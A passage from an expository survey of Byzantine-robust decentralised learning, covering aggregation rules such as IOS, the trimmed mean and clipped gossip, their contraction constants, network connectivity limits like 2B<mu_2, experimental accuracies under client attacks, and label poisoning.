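In the example, the honest average with equal weights is 4 and the furthest normal value is 3 away from it. When the Byzantine neighbour sends 8, IOS is off by 1.4, so its constant must be at least $1.4/3\approx0.47$. The constant must cover every possible set of normal values and every possible message, so one example gives only a lower limit. The constant also depends on the choice of $W$, because several virtual matrices can describe the same rule.

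For the trimmed mean, *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (Ye, Zhu and Ling, 2023) uses a virtual matrix in which each client gives equal weight to itself and to each of its normal neighbours. If some clients have more normal neighbours than others, the matrix's columns generally don't sum to one, as in the line of three hospitals with equal weights.

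The virtual matrix of IOS is always doubly stochastic. It is the original symmetric matrix with the Byzantine clients' rows and columns deleted, and with the weight that each normal client gave to Byzantine neighbours added to that client's weight on itself. The rows therefore still sum to one. The remaining entries change only on the diagonal, so the matrix stays symmetric and its columns also sum to one.

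This description of IOS comes with a bound on its contraction constant. Let $s$ be the largest total weight that any normal client $m$ gives to $q_m$ of its neighbours. If $s<1/3$ and no client underestimates its number of Byzantine neighbours, Wu, Chen and Ling prove that

$$\rho_{\text{agg}}\le\frac{12\,s}{1-3s}.$$

In the example $s=1/6$, so the bound is 4, but with those normal values no message can produce a ratio above about 0.5.

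### Two castles that never agree

A server sends every client the same result, so the clients agree even if the result is poor. Without a server, a robust aggregator can prevent agreement altogether, even if every client is normal.

Wu, Chen and Ling demonstrate this with six normal clients in two groups of three, which they call castles. Each client is linked to the other two in its castle and to two of the three in the opposite castle. The clients estimate a single number. Those in one castle start at $z_1$ and have local loss $(\theta-z_1)^2$, and those in the other start at $z_2$ and have local loss $(\theta-z_2)^2$.

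Every client is already at the minimum of its own loss, so its gradient is zero and its parameter changes only through aggregation. A client in the first castle sees three copies of $z_1$, including its own, and two copies of $z_2$. The median is $z_1$, so the client stays where it is. Clients in the other castle likewise stay at $z_2$, so the two castles never agree. Mixing the median with some of the client's own parameter changes nothing, because the two are equal. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all messages, and Krum, which adopts the message closest to its nearest neighbours among the others, can fail in the same way.

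Plain averaging brings the castles together quickly. With $z_1=0$, $z_2=10$ and no gradient steps, equal weights of 1/5 move the two castles to 4 and 6 in one round and to 4.8 and 5.2 in the next. The trimmed mean with $b=1$ also brings them together. A client in the first castle discards one 0 and one 10 from its neighbours' values and averages the remaining 0 and 10 with its own 0, which gives 3.33. With $b=2$ it would discard all four neighbours' values, and the disagreement would be permanent. BRIDGE prevents this by requiring each client to have at least $2b+1$ neighbours.

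IOS with $q=1$ halves the gap between the castles in each round. With $q=2$, each client discards both messages from the opposite castle, so the gap never closes. The two discarded neighbours have a combined weight of 2/5, above the theorem's limit of 1/3. A client that overestimates the number of bad neighbours can therefore cut itself off from good ones.

### Unequal and manipulated weights

The other failure affects even a rule with a contraction constant of zero. If its virtual matrix is not doubly stochastic, the clients minimise an unequally weighted average of their losses, as they would under plain averaging with such a matrix. Algorithms such as push-sum can correct for unequal influence in networks without attackers, but they need extra messages, which Byzantine clients could also falsify.

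With the trimmed mean, an attacker can also influence the weights. If the Byzantine neighbour in the earlier example sends 6, the trimmed mean discards 1 and 7 and keeps the 6. Since 6 lies between the two discarded normal values, it equals $\tfrac16\cdot1+\tfrac56\cdot7$, so the client's result is still an average of normal values, with slightly different weights.

If a Byzantine value survives the trimming, at most $b-1$ of the other neighbours' values are Byzantine, so the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest values each include a normal one. The surviving value must lie between these two normal values. A Byzantine client can therefore change how much influence each normal client has, in every coordinate and every round, but it cannot move the result outside the range of the normal clients' values.

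Unequal influence does no systematic harm if all normal clients draw their data from the same distribution. Under this assumption, Fang and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean brings every normal client close to the true parameter for strongly convex losses, with a learning rate that falls like $1/t$. Leaving out logarithms and the dimension of the parameter, the remaining error is of order

$$\sqrt{\|a\|^2/n},$$

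where $a$ is an unknown vector of influence weights on the normal clients. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so $\|a\|^2$ lies between 1 and one over the number of normal clients. Equal weights would give root-N accuracy over all the normal clients' data. If one client had all the weight, the error would be no better than learning alone. The proof does not determine where between these limits a given network falls.

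The guarantee also needs a well-connected network. If we remove all Byzantine clients, and then any $b$ further incoming links to each normal client, some group of at least $b+1$ clients must still be able to reach all the others. Nobody knows an efficient way to check this for a given network, but Fang and colleagues found that random networks usually satisfy it when every client has more than $2b$ neighbours. For non-convex losses, their guarantee holds only if the clients start close to a stationary point around which the expected loss is strongly convex.

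### The error bound

Wu, Chen and Ling allow normal clients to have different data and neural-network-like losses. Their yardstick is again the normal clients' average squared gradient over $K$ rounds. Write $R$ for the number of normal clients, and let $H^t$ be their mean squared distance from their common average after round $t$. The bound uses two measures of variation. The noise from computing gradients on random batches has variance at most $\delta_{\text{in}}^2$, and the squared distance between any normal client's gradient and the normal clients' average gradient is at most $\delta_{\text{out}}^2$. If the learning rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, the yardstick in the limit of long training is at most a constant times

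$$\big(\underbrace{\rho_{\text{agg}}^2R}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{\chi^2}_{\text{mixing}}\big)\Big(\frac{\delta_{\text{in}}^2}{R}\underbrace{\limsup_{K\to\infty}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\mathbb E[H^t]}_{\text{consensus}}+\delta_{\text{in}}^2+\delta_{\text{out}}^2\Big).$$

The *estimation error* comes from the difference between the rule's output and the honest average. It is zero if there are no Byzantine clients and the rule returns the honest average.

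The *mixing error* $\chi^2$ measures how far the virtual matrix of the normal clients is from doubly stochastic. It is the squared network balance, $\mathrm{SE}^2$, of that matrix. Here $\chi^2$ multiplies $\delta_{\text{out}}^2$, just as $\mathrm{SE}^2(W)$ multiplies a mean squared gradient in the square of Wu, Huang and Wang's bound for plain averaging.

The *consensus error* is the total disagreement over all rounds. In the two-castle example, the disagreement never shrinks, so the sum grows without limit and the bound is useless. To exclude such cases, the theorem requires

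$$\rho_{\text{agg}}<\frac{\lambda}{8\sqrt R},\qquad \lambda=1-\big\|\big(I-\tfrac1R\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\big)W\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ is $1-(1-\gamma)^2$ if $W$ is symmetric and doubly stochastic with spectral gap $\gamma$. The disagreement is then at most of order $\alpha^2$, so it fades as the learning rate falls. What remains is a floor of order $(\rho_{\text{agg}}^2R+\chi^2)(\delta_{\text{in}}^2+\delta_{\text{out}}^2)$, multiplied by a factor that grows rapidly as $\rho_{\text{agg}}$ approaches its limit.

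This floor, like the one in He, Karimireddy and Jaggi's bound, doesn't shrink as clients collect more data, even if all normal clients share the true parameter $\theta_0$. This is because $\delta_{\text{out}}$ has to cover every parameter value, and the normal clients' gradients can differ widely at parameters far from $\theta_0$.

The condition on $\rho_{\text{agg}}$ is very strict. Since $\lambda$ is at most 1, $\rho_{\text{agg}}$ must be below 0.04 for ten normal clients and 0.0125 for a hundred. In a fully linked network with a single Byzantine client, the proven bound for IOS meets this condition only if there are more than 9,000 normal clients. The condition is strict partly because the proof bounds the largest squared deviation of any one client by the sum over all clients. Ye and colleagues later obtained a floor with $\rho_{\text{agg}}^2$ in place of $\rho_{\text{agg}}^2R$ for strongly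 convex losses with bounded gradients, but they need the same condition for consensus.

### Which rules meet the conditions

Wu, Chen and Ling use the bound to derive two design requirements: a contraction constant small enough for consensus and a doubly stochastic virtual matrix. They check eight rules, including FABA, which is IOS without the specially built weights, and two forms of clipping, which shortens messages far from a reference point. The contraction constants are for a fully linked network with a fraction $\varrho$ of Byzantine clients and omit constant factors. The last column is for networks with some links missing.

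| Rule | Contraction constant | Can be small enough | Doubly stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $1+\varrho$ | no | no |
| Geometric median | $(1-\varrho)/(1-2\varrho)$ | no | no |
| Krum | $M-q$ | no | no |
| Trimmed mean | $\varrho(1-\varrho)/(1-2\varrho)^2$ | yes | no |
| FABA | $\varrho/(1-3\varrho)$ | yes | no |
| Centred clipping | $\varrho$ | yes | no |
| Self-centred clipping | $\varrho$ | yes | yes |
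| IOS | $\varrho/(1-3\varrho)$ | yes | yes |

The constants in the first three rows do not approach zero when there are few Byzantine clients, which fits the two-castle result. Self-centred clipping meets both requirements in theory, but its clipping thresholds depend on distances between normal clients' parameters that no client can observe.

For a fully linked network with $B$ Byzantine and $R$ normal clients, the table from Ye and colleagues gives the trimmed mean a constant of $2B/R$ times the smaller of $\sqrt R$ and the square root of the number of parameters. The constant therefore stops growing with model size once the model has more than $R$ parameters. If IOS discards exactly the Byzantine messages, its constant is $B/R$. With two Byzantine clients, ten normal clients and a large model, the constant is 1.26 for the trimmed mean and 0.2 for IOS. The extra factor arises because the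 trimmed mean can choose different neighbours in every coordinate.

### Experiments

Fang and colleagues tested BRIDGE on handwritten digits with 50 clients, each holding 1,200 images. Each pair of clients was linked with probability 0.5. Without Byzantine clients, a linear classifier reached about 88% accuracy with either the trimmed mean or plain averaging. When two or four Byzantine clients sent random vectors, plain averaging failed, while the trimmed mean and the median still produced fairly accurate models.

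They also gave each client images of only one digit, with five clients per digit, a case their theorem doesn't cover. With up to two Byzantine clients, accuracy was as good as with evenly mixed data, but with four it was about nine points lower. If all four hold the same digit, 80% of that digit's images are missing from training, and no aggregation rule can replace them.

Random vectors are easy to recognise as outliers. Wu, Chen and Ling used more sophisticated attacks on a two-castle network of ten normal and two Byzantine clients. Each normal client held images of a single digit, and the clients trained a softmax classifier together. The Byzantine clients attacked in one of five ways:

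- *Noise:* they sent the average of the normal neighbours' parameters plus random noise.
- *Sign flip:* they sent that average with the opposite sign.
- *Isolation:* they chose messages that made the receiving client's plain average equal to its own parameter, as if it had no neighbours.
- *Copying:* they repeated the parameter of a random normal neighbour.
- *Small shift:* they moved the average by a modest amount, so that the message stayed close to the normal ones.

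The table gives the normal clients' average accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | No attack | Noise | Sign flip | Isolation | Copying | Small shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 91.7 | 15.8 | 49.0 | 10.0 | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| Median | 77.6 | 80.2 | 74.6 | 33.4 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| Krum | 17.5 | 19.7 | 10.1 | 19.7 | 29.2 | 82.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 91.7 | 90.1 | 72.0 | 58.5 | 87.2 | 77.9 |
| IOS | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 82.8 |

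The median and Krum lose accuracy even without an attack, as expected from their large contraction constants. The trimmed mean is vulnerable to isolation because it discards twice as many messages as there are suspected attackers, so at least half of the discarded messages come from normal clients.

IOS loses almost no accuracy under the first three attacks. Under the other two, it does worse than the plain average, by 2.8 points for copying and 8.3 points for small shifts. The numerical example with the value 8 suggests that this happens because IOS can discard a normal message instead of a Byzantine one when the two are close, and here each normal client is the only one with its digit. FABA's accuracy is within 0.1 points of IOS's in every column because every client in this network has the same number of neighbours and both rules use the same weights.

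When all clients had the same mix of digits, they could gain little from cooperating. A client working alone reached 90.2%, and no rule exceeded 91.7%. Under the sign flip, the median and the trimmed mean reached only 87.0% and 86.1%, so clients would have done better alone. IOS reached 91.7%.

To test the effect of the virtual matrix, Wu, Chen and Ling built an "octopus" network in which clients have different numbers of neighbours, so FABA's virtual matrix is not doubly stochastic. When each client held data for only one digit, IOS was between 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points more accurate than FABA, with or without an attack. In this test, the mixing error therefore lowered accuracy only slightly compared with the losses from choosing a rule that cannot reach consensus.

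Ye and colleagues tested IOS in networks of 12 and 100 clients, with and without random noise that clients add to their messages to protect privacy. Ling co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent replication. Under sign flips, the trimmed mean became unstable without the noise and failed with it, while IOS worked well in both cases. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the contraction constant and the mixing error. For the 12-client network, they report that $\rho_{\text{agg}}^2+\chi^2$ was 2.06 for the trimmed mean and 0.11 for IOS.

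The IOS figure, which corresponds to a constant of 1/3, holds only if the rule discards every Byzantine message. If one survives, the same lemma allows a constant as large as 15. Both values are far above the consensus theorem's limit of 0.04, so the theory does not yet explain why IOS succeeds in experiments on these networks.

### What a client has to know

The median needs no information about the attackers, but the trimmed mean needs $b$, and IOS needs an estimate $q_m$ for each client. The theorem requires $q_m$ to be at least the client's true number of Byzantine neighbours. Suppose the client in the first example has a second Byzantine neighbour that also sends 20, but the client still uses $q=1$. IOS then discards only one of them and outputs 6.67, as far off as the plain average was with a single attacker. If the estimate is too high, the client discards normal neighbours, which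 may stop the network from agreeing, as in the two castles example.

To build the weights for IOS with the Metropolis–Hastings rule, each client also has to know how many neighbours its own neighbours have, and a Byzantine client can lie about this. Wu, Chen and Ling suggest that the clients first map the network with an algorithm that tolerates such lies.

All this protects against Byzantine clients, which are a harsher threat than clients with biased data. Clients with biased data average honestly, so their messages stay close to those of their neighbours, but an outlier-resistant rule can still identify them. For example, suppose ten fully connected clients estimate a mean, one of them has biased data, and each uses IOS with $q=1$. At a small learning rate, all the messages are nearly equal, but they differ in proportion to the differences between the clients' local averages. If the biased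 client's local average is the clear outlier, every normal client discards its message in every round. The nine normal clients then settle at the average of their nine local averages, which is the oracle estimate.

Each client has 100 observations of variance 1, so its local average has a standard error of 0.1. The bias of 0.32 that matches the pooled sampling error is about three times as large, so the biased client will usually be the outlier. IOS may miss smaller biases, but they do less harm.

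The Byzantine assumption does more harm in sparse networks. If B, the middle hospital in the line of three, has biased data and A and C use IOS with $q=1$, A and C each discard the only message they receive and learn alone. Plain averaging would still let them learn from each other through B.

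## How many abnormal clients a network can tolerate

The trimmed mean and IOS discard suspicious messages, and a client that discards too many cuts itself off from its normal neighbours. Clipping keeps every message but limits how far each one can move the client's model. Work on clipping has produced a condition relating the number of Byzantine neighbours a network can tolerate to how well its normal clients are connected.

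### Clipped gossip

In *clipped gossip*, the rule of He and colleagues, client $m$ takes the difference between each neighbour's parameter and its own. It shortens any difference longer than a radius $\tau$ to exactly that length, then moves by the weighted sum of the results:

$$\theta_m^{\text{new}}=\theta_m+\sum_k w_{mk}\,\mathrm{clip}(\theta_k-\theta_m,\tau),\qquad \mathrm{clip}(z,\tau)=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\|z\|}\Big)\,z .$$

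A neighbour with weight $w$ can therefore move the client by at most $w\tau$, whatever it sends.

In the earlier example, a client with value 4 has four normal neighbours, which send 1, 3, 5 and 7, and one Byzantine neighbour, with equal weights of 1/6. With a clipping radius of 3, the normal differences $-3$, $-1$, $1$ and $3$ are unchanged and cancel. The Byzantine neighbour can add at most 3/6, and it adds that much whether it sends 20 or 8, so the client ends at 4.5. IOS gave 4 when the message was 20 and 5.4 when it was 8, and the trimmed mean gave 4.75 both times.

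A smaller radius limits the attacker more but also slows useful movement. If the four normal neighbours all held 10, they would pull the client up by 4 under plain averaging, 2 with a radius of 3, and 0.67 with a radius of 1.

The guarantee uses the spectral gap $\gamma$ of the normal clients' network and the largest total weight $\delta_{\max}$ that any normal client gives to Byzantine neighbours. Let $D^2$ be the normal clients' mean squared distance from their average. With a suitable radius, one round of clipped gossip reduces the expected value of this quantity to at most

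$$\big(1-\gamma+c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}\big)^2D^2 ,$$

where $c$ is a constant and the distance is still measured from the old average. Without Byzantine clients, this is the rate of plain averaging. If the normal clients already agree, $D$ is zero and no attack can separate them. Otherwise, the bound promises progress only if $\delta_{\max}<\gamma^2/c^2$, so halving the spectral gap divides the tolerable weight by four. The training guarantee also needs $\delta_{\max}$ to be at most of order $\gamma^2$. The normal clients' disagreement then shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds.

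The proof sets the radius by

$$\tau^2=\frac{1}{\delta_m}\sum_{k\ \text{normal}}w_{mk}\,\|\theta_k-\theta_m\|^2 ,$$

where $\delta_m$ is the total weight of client $m$'s Byzantine neighbours. In the example, $\tau$ is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. A client cannot compute this without knowing which neighbours are Byzantine, an objection that El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, raise and that also appears in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024). He and colleagues' experiments instead use a radius based on the distances to a client's closest neighbours, which worked well but falls outside the proof.

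### The breakdown point of a median and of a network

Statisticians measure how robust an estimate is by its *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of the data that must be replaced to move the estimate arbitrarily far. The median of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 is 4. Replacing two of the numbers with a million moves it to 7 at most, but replacing three moves it to a million. The median's breakdown point is therefore 3/5 for this list, and it approaches 1/2 as the list grows. Replacing a single number can move the mean arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 1/5 here and approaches zero for longer lists.

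Plain averaging over a network has the same weakness as the mean, because nothing limits the size of a client's bias.

For robust rules, arbitrarily large errors are the wrong test. A client that ignores all messages can never be moved, but it also learns nothing from the others. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, therefore ask whether communication still helps. The normal clients want the average $\bar\theta$ of their starting values. An algorithm is *r-robust* on a network if the normal clients' final values $\theta_m^+$ satisfy

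$$\sum_{m}\|\theta_m^{+}-\bar\theta\|^2\le r\sum_{m}\|\theta_m-\bar\theta\|^2,\qquad r<1,$$

for all starting values and all attacks. The network has broken down when no algorithm can guarantee this.

### The connectivity condition

Here every link has weight one, and $B$ is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any normal client has. The *algebraic connectivity* $\mu_2$ of the normal clients' network is the second-smallest eigenvalue of its *Laplacian*. This matrix has each client's number of normal neighbours on the diagonal, $-1$ for every link and 0 elsewhere. If the network is disconnected, $\mu_2=0$. For the line of three hospitals, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3, so $\mu_2=1$. The balanced mixing matrix on that line is the identity minus a third of the Laplacian, so its spectral gap is a third of $\mu_2$.

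Gaucher and colleagues prove that any guarantee stated in terms of $\mu_2$ and $B$ needs

$$2B<\mu_2 .$$

If $\mu_2\le 2B$, there is a network with these values on which no algorithm is r-robust.

The proof uses three equal-sized groups of clients. Each client is linked to everyone in its own group and to $k$ clients in each of the other two. One group is Byzantine, but the normal clients don't know which. Each normal client then has $k$ Byzantine neighbours, and the graph of normal clients has $\mu_2=2k$, which is exactly the limit.

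Suppose group 1 holds the value 0, group 2 also reports 0, and group 3 reports 10. If group 3 is Byzantine, all normal clients already agree on 0. Their initial error is zero, so r-robustness requires them to stay at 0.

Now suppose that group 2 is normal and holds 10, and group 3 is Byzantine. Group 3 reports 0 to group 1 and 10 to group 2. As before, the clients in group 1 see one group that agrees with them and one that reports 10, so they must again stay at 0. By the same reasoning, group 2 stays at 10. Neither normal group moves, so the error does not fall. In the two-castle example the median kept two groups apart without any attacker, whereas here an attacker keeps them apart whatever algorithm the clients use.

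In a complete network with $R$ normal clients, $\mu_2=R$ and $B$ is the total number of Byzantine clients. The condition becomes $2B<R$, so fewer than a third of all clients may be Byzantine, a limit long known in distributed computing. In a network of 100 clients, the condition allows up to 33 Byzantine clients.

Gaucher and colleagues also give a practical rule. Each client clips its differences from its neighbours at the $2B$-th largest distance, then multiplies the sum of the clipped differences by a step size. In the earlier example, with $B=1$, the distances are 16, 3, 3, 1 and 1, so the radius is 3. This rule is r-robust if $4B<\mu_2$, which allows 19 Byzantine clients out of 100 in a complete network. A version that knows which neighbours are Byzantine works whenever $2B<\mu_2$. It is an open question whether a practical rule can do the same.

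In a complete network with 100 normal clients, the practical clipping rule allows 24 Byzantine clients. The earlier consensus condition of Wu, Chen and Ling allows only one, even if IOS discards exactly the right messages. Both IOS and the clipping rule need a limit on the number of Byzantine neighbours in advance.

Byzantine clients can also stall training by withholding messages. If normal clients stop waiting once at most $B$ messages are missing, the same proof technique gives the condition $8B<\mu_2$, which allows up to 11 Byzantine clients out of 100 in a complete network.

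### Why sparse networks are hard

For sparse networks, the condition depends on much more than the share of Byzantine neighbours. As an example, suppose the normal clients form a ring, each linked to the nearest few on both sides, and each also has one Byzantine neighbour. The following numbers come from the exact formula for the ring's eigenvalues.

| Normal clients in the ring | Normal neighbours needed for $2B<\mu_2$ | Normal neighbours needed for $4B<\mu_2$ |
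|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 8 | 10 |
| 100 | 24 | 30 |

In a complete network, two normal neighbours per client would be enough for the middle column and four for the last. In the ring of 100, one Byzantine neighbour among 25 is close to the limit, because information takes many rounds to travel around the ring and an attacker can interfere in each round.

Even where the practical rule works, it works more slowly. With 20 normal clients and $B=1$, one round in a complete network reduces the mean squared error to at most 20% of its previous value. In the ring with ten normal neighbours per client, one round is only guaranteed to reduce it to at most 95%.

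Further rounds bring the clients closer together, but each also lets the attackers shift the average a little. In the complete network of 20, the upper bound on the squared error rises from 20% of the initial variance after one round to 65% after many.

A network that misses the condition does not necessarily fail. The theorem constructs one failing network for each pair of values, and another network with the same $\mu_2$ may tolerate more abnormal clients. He and colleagues give an example in which sparseness alone causes the failure. There are two groups of $n$ clients, and each client is linked to all others in its group. A single link joins the groups, and one Byzantine client has a link to each. All clients in group 1 hold 0. In the first scenario, group 2 also holds 0, and the Byzantine client imitates a member of a third group that holds 1. In the second, group 2 holds 1, and the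 Byzantine client imitates a member of a third group that holds 0. Group 1 receives the same information in both scenarios, but the correct average is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Whatever value its clients choose, they are wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the scenarios, however large the groups are.

The weak point in this network is the single link between the groups. He and colleagues tested the network on handwritten digits without attackers, with digits 0 to 4 in one group and 5 to 9 in the other. The geometric median, the trimmed mean and a third robust rule reached only 50% accuracy, because each client discarded the one message from the other group as an outlier. Clipped gossip was as accurate as plain averaging. Adding one random link between the groups raised the spectral gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286. Since the tolerable weight scales with $\gamma^2$, the extra link should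 allow about 3.4 times as much Byzantine weight. He and colleagues recommend adding random links for this reason.

The *spectral heterogeneity* attack of Gaucher and colleagues targets such weak points using the eigenvector for $\mu_2$. The signs of its entries typically split the network into the two parts with the weakest connection between them, and the Byzantine clients push these parts away from each other. In tests on 26 normal clients in two groups of 13, each client had eight links to the other group, so $\mu_2=16$. For this network, no general guarantee is possible with eight or more Byzantine neighbours per client, and the practical rule has a proof for up to three.

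In an experiment on handwritten digits, this attack did more damage to clipped gossip and IOS than two established attacks did, while the practical clipping rule held up well. Each setting ran only once, so small differences between rules could be due to chance.

### Redrawing neighbours and training faster

One way to address any weak points in a fixed sparse network is to change the network constantly. In El Mrini and colleagues' method, every normal client requests the models of $s$ randomly chosen clients in each round and combines them with a robust aggregator. Normal clients use only the models they requested, so attackers cannot flood them with messages.

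A client that samples at random could by chance draw a sample that is mostly Byzantine. The analysis therefore uses an upper bound $\hat b$ on the number of Byzantine clients in a sample, which holds with high probability for all clients in all rounds. The ratio $\hat b/(s+1)$ is called the *effective adversarial fraction*. If the share of Byzantine clients in the network is fixed and below one half, a sample size that grows logarithmically with the number of clients keeps this fraction below one half.

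The constants matter for small networks. With 1,000 clients, a tenth of them Byzantine, 1,000 rounds and a 99% probability of success, a sample of 594 is sufficient, which is more than half the network. With 100,000 clients, a sample of 732 is sufficient, which is less than 1% of the network. In experiments on digits and photographs with up to 20% Byzantine clients, the method was about as accurate as rules in which all clients contact each other, and more robust than methods on fixed networks that use the same amount of communication.

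The spectral gap no longer appears in the bound, which levels off at a floor of order

$$\frac{\hat b+1}{s+1}\,G^2 ,$$

where $G^2$ limits how much the normal clients' gradients differ. In exchange, the method assumes that any client can contact any other and that all share a clock. Hospitals whose contracts permit exchange only with certain partners cannot use it.

Recent work has reduced training time on networks that must stay sparse. Training with $M$ clients can reduce batch noise $M$-fold, but only after an initial phase, which is longer on poorly connected networks. Existing robust methods need on the order of $\gamma^{-6}$ rounds to get through this phase. *Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks* (Li, Cao and Song, ICML 2026) reduces this to order $\gamma^{-2}$ when few clients are Byzantine. With a gap $\gamma$ of 0.1, and ignoring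 constants, the factor falls from a million to a hundred.

Li and colleagues start from Exact Diffusion, an algorithm that corrects the error caused by clients taking gradient steps on different data. Combining it directly with a robust aggregator lets errors build up from round to round, so they scale down the correction steps. The limit $2B<\mu_2$ applies to every algorithm, so faster training cannot change it.

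### Error on new data

The floors so far concern the loss on the clients' training data. A model can also do worse on new observations than on its training data, and this difference is the *generalisation error*. More data normally shrinks it towards zero. Ye and Ling (2024), in *Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks*, first analysed this error for robust decentralised training and found a term that remains even with unlimited training data. They measure how much the trained model changes when one training observation is replaced, and they assume that all gradients stay below a fixed length.

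Ye, Sun and Ling (2025), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*, dropped that assumption. For strongly convex losses, and a number of rounds proportional to the amount of data, their bound on the generalisation error is of order

$$\frac{1}{Rn}+\big(4\rho_{\text{agg}}^2R+\chi^2\big)\big(\delta_{\text{in}}^2+\delta_{\text{out}}^2\big),$$

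up to logarithms and factors for the starting point and the variation between gradients. The symbols are those of the training bound for robust aggregators: $\rho_{\text{agg}}$ is the contraction constant, $\chi^2$ the imbalance of the virtual mixing matrix, and the last bracket the batch noise plus the difference between clients. The second term does not depend on $n$. It is zero if the rule returns an honest, balanced average.

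Ye and colleagues' explanation is that Byzantine messages act like corrupted observations in the training set, so the set misrepresents the true distribution however large it grows. Their result is an upper bound, though, so it does not prove that the generalisation error stays above zero. It also assumes that the best model fits the data perfectly, which excludes regressions with noisy responses, such as the blood marker example.

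Ye and colleagues also compare the network with a client that trains alone. The lone client's bound is of order $1/n$ plus a term for how much its data differ from everyone's. If all normal clients draw from the same distribution, that term is zero, and with enough data a client does better alone than in a network with Byzantine members. If the clients' data differ greatly and each has few observations, cooperation is better.

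Their experiment with two Byzantine clients out of ten, on digits split very unevenly, fits the second case because the client training alone had a much larger generalisation error. The comparison assumes the goal is to perform well on all clients' data. A hospital that only wants to predict well for its own patients would not count the difference between its data and other clients' data as an error.

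### Limits for clients that are biased but honest

The guarantees above also cover clients that follow the algorithm but have bad data. The impossibility results may not apply to these clients, because the attacks used to prove them may require behaviour that bad data cannot produce.

The three-group proof requires the Byzantine group to report 0 to one group and 10 to the other, but a biased client sends the same parameter to all its neighbours and keeps averaging. If the third group only started at a wrong value $v$, plain averaging would bring all three groups to agree on $(0+10+v)/3$, which would be wrong. In the two-group example, the attacker has to imitate a whole group that does not exist. The arguments for the limits of one third and $2B<\mu_2$ therefore rely on an active attacker.

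Even if every client is honest, a network can tolerate abnormal clients only if they are fewer than half. Suppose 50 hospitals have data that fit $\theta_0$ and 50 have data that fit $-\theta_0$. Swapping the labels "normal" and "abnormal" leaves the data unchanged, so no algorithm can tell which half is normal without outside information, however dense the network is.

Differences between normal clients also limit accuracy when there is no attacker. Suppose nine clients have a local mean of 0 and the tenth has a local mean of 2. The correct average is 0.2 if the tenth client is normal but unusual, and 0 if its records are wrong. The data are identical in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.1 in one of them. This ambiguity disappears if all normal clients share one true parameter and have enough data, because the tenth client must then be abnormal.

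Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, studied the breakdown of a network whose corrupted clients start with false rankings but average honestly. Each client holds a ranking of the same options and turns it into numerical scores. Random pairs of neighbours repeatedly average their scores, and each client then converts the result back into a ranking. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted clients that can reverse the order of a given number of pairs of options in the final ranking.

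As the normal clients' disagreement fades, the lower bound on the fraction of abnormal clients a network can tolerate goes up, but the spread of false rankings limits this increase. In simulations with 3,000 clients and seven options, where the corrupted clients held the reverse of the true ranking, the measured threshold fell slightly as the number of exchanges grew from 10,000 to 20,000 (about 7 to 13 per client). It stayed well above the proven worst case.

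A ranking can stay the same despite small errors that would change a parameter. It changes only when errors in the scores make two options swap places, so a few false rankings may have no effect.

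## When plain averaging beats outlier-resistant rules

Outlier-resistant rules work well when most unusual messages are bad. If the normal clients have very different data, many unusual messages are sound, and the rules discard or shrink those too. Peng and colleagues show that plain averaging can then be more accurate, provided that the abnormal clients do nothing worse than train on wrong labels.

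### Why wrong labels do limited damage

Their setting is *label poisoning*. A poisoned client has uncorrupted features, such as images, but some or all of its labels are wrong. It otherwise follows the algorithm, which here takes the gradient step before averaging. For example, some users of a social network might corrupt a shared moderation model by labelling harmful posts as safe.

Let $f$ be the average of the normal clients' losses. The analysis assumes that, at every parameter $\theta$,

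$$\|\nabla L_m(\theta)-\nabla f(\theta)\|\le\begin{cases}\xi & \text{if client } m \text{ is normal,}\\ A & \text{if client } m \text{ is poisoned.}\end{cases}$$

No finite $A$ exists for a Byzantine client, but the model can guarantee one for a client with wrong labels. In softmax regression, the part of the gradient for class $k$ is the feature vector times $p_k-y_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of the class and $y_k$ is 1 if the label is $k$ and 0 otherwise. This factor lies between $-1$ and 1 whatever the label, so a wrong label cannot make the gradient arbitrarily long.

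*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) used this fact in an earlier analysis of systems with a central server. For $C$ classes and non-negative features such as pixel values, the paper proves that $A$ and $\xi$ are both at most $2\sqrt C$ times the length of the longest average feature vector of any client. If each normal client has a class of its own, $\xi$ is also at least $(1-1/R)(1-1/C)$ times the length of the longest such vector among the $R$ normal clients. With nine normal clients and ten digits, these factors are 6.3 and 0.8, so $A$ is at most about eight times $\xi$ if the poisoned client's features are of similar size. In the paper's experiments with one digit per client, the measured $A$ and $\xi$ were close to each other.

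When normal clients have similar data, $\xi$ is small and $A$ can be much larger.

### The proof for plain averaging

The clients average with a doubly stochastic mixing matrix. Let $\bar\theta^{\,t}$ be the mean of all $M$ clients' parameters, poisoned clients included. Averaging with such a matrix leaves this mean unchanged, so only the gradient steps move it:

$$\bar\theta^{\,t+1}=\bar\theta^{\,t}-\frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla L_m(\theta_m^{\,t}).$$

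Suppose for a moment that all clients hold the same parameter $\theta$. Let $\delta$ be the *global contamination rate*, which is the fraction $\varrho$ of abnormal clients in the whole network, and let $\bar g(\theta)$ be the poisoned clients' average gradient. The mean then follows the gradient

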